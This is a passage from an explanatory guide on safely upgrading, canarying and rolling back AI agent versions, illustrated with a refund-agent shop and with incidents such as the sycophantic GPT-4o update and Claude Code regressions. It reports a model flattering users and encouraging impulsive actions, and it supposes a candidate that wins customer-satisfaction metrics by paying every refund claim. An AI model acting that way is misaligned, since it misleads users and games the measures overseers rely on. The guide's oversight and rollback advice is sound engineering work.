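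The shop might require that the share of correct decisions rise by at least one percentage point, that accuracy on expensive orders fall by no more than two, and that the agent never have permission to refund more than the price paid. No gain in accuracy can make up for failing the last check. The shop must set δ and ε beforehand and, as with the policy, test the candidate on fresh cases.

Lonkar compares the new model with the incumbent on the main goals, but with a fixed older version, the reference, on the protected abilities. If each upgrade were instead compared with its predecessor on those abilities and allowed to lose two points, five upgrades could lose ten. When the operator replaces the reference, Lonkar requires a direct comparison of the old and new references and adds any loss that comparison permits to the total. An operator who rents its models has to run this comparison before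 the provider withdraws the old reference.

An observed gain of one point doesn't satisfy a requirement of one point, because it could be luck. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, a mathematical result that limits how far an average of independent scores is likely to stray from its true value. For a single comparison, the candidate passes only if:

observed gain − √(2 ln(1/e) ÷ n) ≥ δ

Here n is the number of cases both versions handle, and e is the accepted chance of error. With n = 1,000 and e = 0.05, the square root is 0.077, a margin of 7.7 percentage points. Under the new policy, the candidate agrees with staff on whether to act or hold in 91% of the shadow-run cases, one point more than the incumbent. Even if those cases had been fresh, the shop could conclude only that the candidate's true agreement rate is at most 6.7 points below the incumbent's. Reducing the margin to one point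 would take about 60,000 blind decisions, or 3,000 hours of staff time.

The margin is wide because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variation possible within the range of scores. When two models handle most cases identically, the difference between their scores varies much less. If they differ on 160 of 1,000 cases, as in the earlier comparison of action rates, the usual paired calculation gives a one-sided margin of about two points. Lonkar acknowledges that tighter methods exist.

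The full procedure is even stricter because it divides the 5% among all the tests and all future candidates. For the first candidate and three tests, the margin at 1,000 cases grows to 10.3 points. If a language model does the scoring, the shop also has to measure how far the model's scores differ from those of a trusted procedure, such as blind staff decisions. With 1,000 cases for that measurement, the total margin is about 31 points, before subtracting any bias found. By Lonkar's planning formula, reliably accepting a candidate whose gain exceeds δ by ten points could take about 84,600 cases per test, or more than eight weeks of the shop's requests.

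Lonkar has not tested the framework on a real agent. In a simulation with random numbers, an automated scorer overrated new versions by 25 points. Without a correction for this, the rule accepted at least one harmful version in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated upgrade campaigns. With the correction, it accepted no harmful versions. When the correction came from unrepresentative cases, the rule accepted a harmful version in every campaign. A shop can use the three conditions to write down in advance how it will decide, but it would need a less conservative calculation to adopt a new version that isn't dramatically better.

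### Faults that staged releases missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had tested the update with offline evaluations, hands-on use by experts and a small A/B test. The evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the update because the A/B test users had responded well.

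The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the measures were flawed. They included thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, so the test partly measured what the training had rewarded. Similarly, if the shop judged its canary by customer satisfaction, a candidate that paid every refund claim would do very well. The shop needs at least one measure that customers' approval can't improve, such as the number of premature refunds that staff find in their checks.

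OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns. The shop can do the same by letting experienced staff stop a canary if its figures look fine but they find its decisions strange.

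Faults can also escape notice because they affect only some cases. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that its coding agent had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the harness and its settings:

| Change | In effect | Who noticed a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default |
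| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Limits on message length in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Users with coding tasks that suffered from shorter messages |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. At first, Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the faults. The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce.

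A canary would have caught the bug only if it ran long enough to include resumed sessions and someone examined those sessions separately. For the refund agent, the equivalent of a resumed session is a customer who returns three days later with a receipt. Even if the canary included such customers, the overall average could hide a fault that affected only them.

Several weeks of internal testing had missed the third fault, which came from length limits in the prompt. Anthropic found it by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had introduced the limits on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a comparison with the previous week would have mixed the effects of the new model and the new prompt. It has since promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while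 before wider release, for any change that might make the agent less capable.

### A waiting period at Anthropic

An operator can also restrict a new model by the kind of work it does. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at developing future models, as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

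Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. Unlike a canary, the wait is mainly meant to keep a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, though it also gives Anthropic two weeks to notice faults first. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days and has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

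Two weeks may be enough to reveal frequent faults, but the 3/n rule applies here too. What the company learns also depends on how much exempt work the model does and how closely people check it. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, objects that the company decides which research counts as safety work. A shop that lets its candidate handle only "simple" refunds can have the same problem. If the team running the canary can redefine "simple" from week to week, the limit no longer restricts the candidate, so the shop should fix the definition before the canary starts and have the harness enforce it.

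## Switching back: the policy flag and its limits

When a stop rule ends the canary, the policy flag sends the shop's refund requests back to the incumbent. The switch is quick, but it affects only new requests. The shop still has to take over the candidate's open cases and correct any harm the candidate has already done.

### What the flag selects

The flag holds the shop's version number for its tested combination of model, prompt, effort level, tools and policy. That version should also specify the memory format. If the shop switches back only the model, each part left at the candidate's version can cause a new fault.

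| Part left at the candidate's version | What could go wrong with the incumbent |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Wording meant to restrain the candidate makes the incumbent too hesitant |
| Effort level | The old model doesn't offer that level, so requests fail |
| Policy | Sound refusals wait for approval |
| Tool definitions | The incumbent fills in a field that the new refund tool rejects |
| Memory format | The harness can't find facts that the incumbent needs |

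The version also has to name an exact model. tianpan.co's *Model Rollback Velocity* points out that the provider may have moved an alias to a newer model since the upgrade, so restoring the old alias may not restore the old model. The post recommends recording the old pinned version next to the new one.

Anthropic added limits on message length while preparing its coding agent for Opus 4.7, but the limits also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It has since added guidance that a change meant for one model should apply only to that model.

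GitLab's *AI Model Migration Playbook*, last modified in June 2024, tells developers to put a change of default model behind a feature flag because they may need to reverse it quickly. However, a flag on the default doesn't affect any GitLab chat tool that specifies its own model. GitLab's move from Claude 2.1 to Claude 3.0 also required a different programming interface. An operator making such a change has to keep the code for the old interface for as long as it may need to switch back.

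Parts of the old version can also disappear. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing customers' reusable prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move the text into their own code. A shop that kept its old prompt only there could not restore it after the shutdown.

### When the harness reads the flag

Each case keeps the model it started with, so the harness needs to read the version number only when a case opens. But a shop that has just found wrong refunds can't wait for the candidate's open cases to close, so it needs a second setting that lists the versions that may act. The policy software checks this list right before every action.

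The check has to come last because work can stall between the decision and the action. In October 2025, several copies of an AWS program were updating the network addresses of DynamoDB, the company's database service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and then stalled. By the time it applied the plan, another copy had applied a newer one. The old plan replaced the newer one, and a clean-up process then deleted the old plan, along with the service's addresses. Customers could not open new connections for nearly three hours.

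A refund can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the policy software allows a refund at 10:00, the manager stops the candidate at 10:05, and a slow payment queue reaches the refund at 10:10. The money goes out unless the software checks the list again at that point.

### If the flag service fails

Many operators use a flag service such as LaunchDarkly, and these services can fail. In October 2025, an AWS outage left some LaunchDarkly customers in the US unable to log in or change their flags. During the recovery, LaunchDarkly made a change to reduce load, but the change overwhelmed the network that delivers flag updates. The error rate for connections from customers' servers reached about 99% worldwide, and the US service did not fully recover until after midnight.

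A shorter outage in July 2026 also affected the management of agent configurations. According to LaunchDarkly's *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026), applications should have continued with their last stored flag values, or with the defaults in their own code if they had none stored. Some applications needed a restart before they could receive updates again.

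In such an outage, one of the shop's servers might keep using the candidate because that was the last value it stored, while another that had just restarted might use the default. The default should therefore be the incumbent's complete version, stored on the shop's own servers. The shop also needs a way to stop the candidate without the flag service. If each version has its own credentials for the payment system, the manager can cancel the candidate's.

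Recovery controls should not depend on the system that has failed. On October 29, 2025, a bad configuration brought down Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs web traffic to customers' applications. Engineers first had to move Microsoft's administration portal off Front Door so that administrators could manage the recovery, according to InfoQ (2025).

### A rollback, step by step

Suppose the canary has run at 10% for three weeks when a staff member finds that the candidate refunded the wrong order. Under the stop rules, one such error ends the canary.

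The shop first stops the candidate from receiving cases or acting, and freezes all other changes. Microsoft blocked further configuration changes to Azure Front Door ten minutes before it began restoring the last working configuration. Without a freeze, automated release software may treat the rollback as an ordinary release and resume the rollout an hour later, according to tianpan.co.

The shop should also look for other ways requests can reach the candidate, such as a nightly job that answers emails. In its availability report for February, GitHub (2026) describes an outage that engineers ended by disabling one kind of cache update. A little over an hour later, a second source of updates that they had not addressed brought services down again.

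The shop then has to decide what happens to each running case. Suppose there are 60:

| State of the case | Cases | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The customer hasn't answered the candidate's question | 40 | The incumbent takes over |
| A proposed action is waiting for approval | 12 | The case pauses until staff decide it themselves |
| A refund is in its one-hour delay | 3 | The harness holds the payment until staff have checked it |
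| The candidate has promised the customer something | 4 | A member of staff takes over |
| The harness has paid a refund but not confirmed it | 1 | Staff check the refund, then the harness sends a standard message |

Only the last case continues to its planned end, because stopping there would leave a customer not knowing where her money was. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets all running requests finish on the old configuration. That is reasonable for web requests, which usually end within moments, but a faulty candidate could do more harm during a refund case that stays open for days.

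When the incumbent takes over, it needs the conversation with the customer, the order record and a list of completed actions. The candidate's private reasoning is better left out, because it may contain the mistake that led to the rollback.

Next, the shop restores the old version. If the new version is handling only 10% of requests, the old one is already handling the rest, so this should be easy. After a full release, the old version may not have run for weeks. An operator that hosts its own models may have reassigned the old model's servers, and discounts for recently used prompts may have lapsed. tianpan.co gives seven hours as the typical time for a model rollback, but offers no data for that figure.

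Switching back also requires the old model to be working. In January 2026, a configuration error during a model update caused an outage of GitHub's Copilot assistant. Engineers reversed the change and the outage ended after 46 minutes, but GitHub (2026) reports that full recovery took another 35 minutes because OpenAI was having trouble with GPT-4.1.

The version saved for switching back can itself be faulty. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that the bad configuration passed every health check during its staged rollout because the crash came later, after the system had saved it as the "last known good" configuration. The shop would make the same mistake if it overwrote the incumbent's version after a quiet week, before most complaints could arrive, so it should keep several old versions.

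The shop then lists the candidate's actions. At 590 actions a week, the canary has produced about 1,770, and checking them all at three minutes each would take nearly 90 hours. Software can first check whether each refunded order belongs to the customer who wrote in, and staff can start with the most expensive of the remaining cases.

Repairs are easiest when the system failed to do something. After a fault stopped GitHub's Dependabot from creating 10% of its automated pull requests over nearly three days, GitHub identified all the failed jobs and restarted them. The shop can also pay a refund that the candidate wrongly refused. But if the candidate wrongly paid one, the shop has to ask for the money back or accept the loss.

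Repairs need the same safeguards as ordinary work. Azure Front Door had another outage earlier that October because engineers cleaned up faulty data by hand, bypassing the system that had stopped it from spreading. If the shop writes a script to pay everyone the candidate wrongly refused, the limit of one refund per item should still apply. Otherwise, customers whom staff have already paid will get the money twice.

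### Switching off only part of the agent

A full rollback brings back the incumbent's mistakes. In the shadow run, the incumbent took 40 premature actions per 1,000 requests, compared with the 30 expected from the candidate under its new policy. If the fault affects only one kind of action, the shop can make a narrower change than a full rollback.

| Response | Extra work for staff at 10% | After a full release |
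|---|---|---|
| Return every case to the incumbent | Little, apart from running cases | Little, apart from running cases |
| Stop the candidate's refusals and have staff decide them | 70 cases a week | 700 cases a week |
| Require approval for every action | 590 actions a week, about 30 hours | 5,900 actions a week, about 295 hours |

Switching off refusals would be enough if the candidate were misreading the return deadline. It would not help with refunds on the wrong order, nor would a lower refund limit, since a $20 refund can also go to the wrong order. When the team doesn't know the cause, the full rollback is safer. Requiring approval for everything is practical in a canary, but after a full release it would take more than seven full-time staff, and they might soon stop reading closely.

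A change to the prompt can limit the damage during a rollback, as it did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI did the full rollback slowly to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. An agent patched this way is a new combination of model and prompt that has not had a shadow run, so it shouldn't stay in place longer than necessary.

LinkedIn has used a narrow switch in its customer support agent. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company's engineers, describes how software improves the agent's prompts, usually every week, by generating variants, testing them and combining the best. LinkedIn versions prompts, search settings and longer-lived knowledge separately, releases them in stages and can return to the previous version if a safeguard fails.

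When bad data contaminated the agent's search index, rebuilding the index would have taken hours. Redirecting queries to content known to be safe cut recovery to minutes. Neither the model nor the prompt changed, so the result is not evidence of how quickly a model can be rolled back. Wang and colleagues also don't report the number of incidents or the exact recovery times.

They also tested the whole system for two weeks, randomly assigning half the users to it and half to the old agent. The self-service rate rose by 9.0 percentage points for questions and 4.8 for cancellations, and routing accuracy rose by 30.6. Because the prompts, search and evaluation all changed together, the trial can't show how much versioning or rollback contributed.

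The shop has to build narrow switches in advance. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) notes that adding a switch during an outage requires the kind of release the team is trying to avoid. After its November 2025 outage, the network company Cloudflare (2025) said it was adding more switches that turn off a feature everywhere at once.

### Why noticing a fault matters more than switching speed

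In May 2026, LaunchDarkly advertised that changes to an agent's configuration take effect in under 200 milliseconds (Help Net Security, *LaunchDarkly adds real-time controls for AI agents in production*). That speed makes almost no difference for a refund agent. If a fault makes 5% of the candidate's actions wrong, the candidate takes about 42 wrong actions a day at full release, out of about 843, and about four a day in a 10% canary.

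| Time until the candidate stops | Wrong actions, 10% canary | Wrong actions, full release |
|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1 hour | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 day | 4 | 42 |
| 3 days | 13 | 126 |
| 34 days | 143 | 1,433 |

If the shop takes three days to notice the fault after a full release, switching back instantly instead of in an hour prevents about two wrong actions. Noticing the fault after one day instead of three prevents 84. Starting with a 10% canary prevents 113, even if noticing still takes three days.

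A delay of three days is realistic, since OpenAI took about that long to conclude that its GPT-4o update was behaving badly. The longest-lasting of Anthropic's three changes to its coding agent stayed in effect for 34 days, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug that deleted the model's reasoning.

Ordinary outages are easier to notice because they produce errors, but engineers may still need hours to find out what to reverse. Cloudflare's outage began at 11:28, and an automated test detected it three minutes later. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the system kept recovering and failing again. It did this because a program was rebuilding a configuration file every five minutes, and at first only some of the files were faulty. The team turned to restoring an older version of the file at 13:37 and had it in place worldwide by 14:30.

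Microsoft had a similar delay when several Azure networking services failed in September 2026. Its *Azure status history* (2026) records that monitoring detected the problem after 13 minutes, but engineers took more than three hours to identify a change worth reversing. They started the rollback 80 minutes later, and it took an hour. They began in one region and checked the result before continuing.

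An alert is useful only if someone responds to it. On February 12, GitHub's monitoring detected failures in its online coding workspaces, but the alerts' severity was too low, which delayed the response. The problems began at 00:51, but GitHub dates the incident from 07:53.

The shop can shorten the delay by having staff check 50 random actions each day, which takes two and a half hours. If 5% of actions are wrong, the first day's sample has a 92% chance of containing at least one wrong action (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). During a 10% canary, staff could check all 84 of the day's actions in just over four hours.

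### Money, messages and files

paddo lists sent emails, posted messages and moved money among the changes that have no undo, only a correcting transaction. Teams have to write the code for that transaction before they need it. For the refund agent, this could be a tool that pays the difference when a refund was too small and records which earlier action it corrects.

If the new version has told a customer that the shop will replace her cracked kettle, switching back to the incumbent doesn't undo that promise. The shop has to honour it or explain the mistake, and a person has to decide which. A second message can correct the facts, but the customer may already have thrown the kettle away.

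For a coding agent, the equivalent is a deleted file, which going back to the old model doesn't restore. The operator can recover a file from a backup or the project's version history, but not if the agent deleted the only copy. Database changes can also block the rollback itself. If the new version removes a column that the old one reads, the old version will fail as soon as the operator switches back to it. paddo advises adding the new structure first and keeping both the old and new structures working until the team is sure it won't go back.

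### Memories written by the new model

If the agent saves notes about customers and products, the incumbent will return to notes that the candidate wrote. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested how well one model can use another's memories. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes, so a model could answer only from memory. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, took turns as the writer, which converts a history into memory, and the reader, which answers from it.

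The researchers compared four formats: the complete transcript, passages found by a search, notes in the model's own words, and records with fixed fields, such as a project and its deadline. The choice of writer matters only for notes and fixed-field records, because the other two formats keep the original text.

| Format | Reader | Accuracy with its own memory | With the other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
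| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, and Qwen did much worse with Llama's, probably because Qwen writes more complete notes. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers, compared with 64.5% for Llama's. Goyal and Ray had predicted an average loss of more than five points when each model used the other's notes, but Llama's gain nearly cancelled out Qwen's loss.

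They tested switches in both directions between two models of similar size from different families, so neither direction was a typical upgrade. They did not test a rollback, because no model returned to a memory that another had been adding to. If the result carries over, the quality of the candidate's notes is what matters after a rollback. A candidate that writes fuller notes than the incumbent could leave the incumbent with better information than it had before.

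Facts missing from inherited notes are hard to recover. When the new reader rewrote the notes without the original history, it never reached 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. With the history, Qwen succeeded for 34 of the 48 histories, at a median cost of $0.76. Llama succeeded for none because it reached its output limit before finishing.

A memory that relies on search can also fail when its embedding model changes. This model turns each passage into a list of numbers so that software can find similar passages. Upgrading the model and reprocessing every passage raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but reprocessing only half the passages raised it by 5.0, and the half-converted index produced no error message. A rollback that restores the old model but leaves some passages in the new form could cause the same silent loss, though the experiment covered only the upgrade. Reprocessing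 everything cost about $0.013 per history.

The study is limited because both models are small by current standards and the researchers designed the fixed records around the same kinds of event they asked about. A shop can still apply its main lesson with little effort by keeping refunds, promises and deadlines in fixed fields and storing the original conversations for as long as its privacy rules allow. The version labels on the notes also let the shop hide the candidate's notes after a rollback and still tell the incumbent which customers have received money.

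After switching back, the shop can test the incumbent's memory by asking it about past cases with known answers. Goyal and Ray found that a 20-question check predicted accuracy on the remaining questions with an average error of about ten points. A check that size can detect a badly damaged memory, but not a small loss.

### When the provider retires the old model

A rollback is possible only while the old model is still available. OpenAI's current schedule has GPT-5 shutting down on December 11, 2026, a day later than the date in a notice that a customer quoted on its forum. An operator who switched from GPT-5 to the recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Sol, on December 5 would have six days to switch back, although the refund agent's canary alone could take two months.

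OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown. Operators should check the dates for each model, since GPT-4.1 is scheduled for only three months, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, so the harness can check daily how long the incumbent will remain available. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity that keeps a model running longer.

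Once the incumbent is gone, the flag needs another destination. The shop could put a second current model, ideally from a different provider, through the same replay and shadow run. Otherwise, it would have to fall back on its staff, who would need about 500 hours a week to decide all 10,000 requests at three minutes each. They could handle the most urgent ones while the team repairs the agent.

### Practising the rollback

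Even under the controlled conditions of the robot-arm simulation, rollback restored safe operation in only 79.8% of cases. A team that first tries rollback during an incident may also find that nobody has written instructions for it. After AWS restored DynamoDB, the system that manages AWS's physical servers became overloaded by a backlog of work. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, and engineers needed about three hours to get the system working.

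Microsoft now rehearses failures of Azure Front Door. In a drill in January 2026, engineers deliberately introduced a faulty configuration. An isolated test process crashed as intended, the update stopped within about five seconds, and customers' traffic was unaffected. In February, they simulated the complete loss of Front Door and confirmed that critical services could run without it. Tiwari and colleagues say the drills also exposed unusual cases, which they don't describe. During the October 2025 outage, servers took about four and a half hours to reload their configurations. In March 2026, recovery from the worst case still took about an hour, against a target of ten minutes.

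The shop can rehearse switching back while its canary is at 2%, when returning every case to the incumbent disturbs few customers. On a quiet morning, the support manager switches the flag without help from the engineers, and someone measures the time until the candidate's last action. The team then tries to list everything the candidate did the previous day and checks that the incumbent can continue the open cases. It repeats the drill with the flag service disconnected. After a full release, the shop should keep sending the old version a few dry-run cases each week, so that it finds any broken tool or missing prompt before it needs to switch back.
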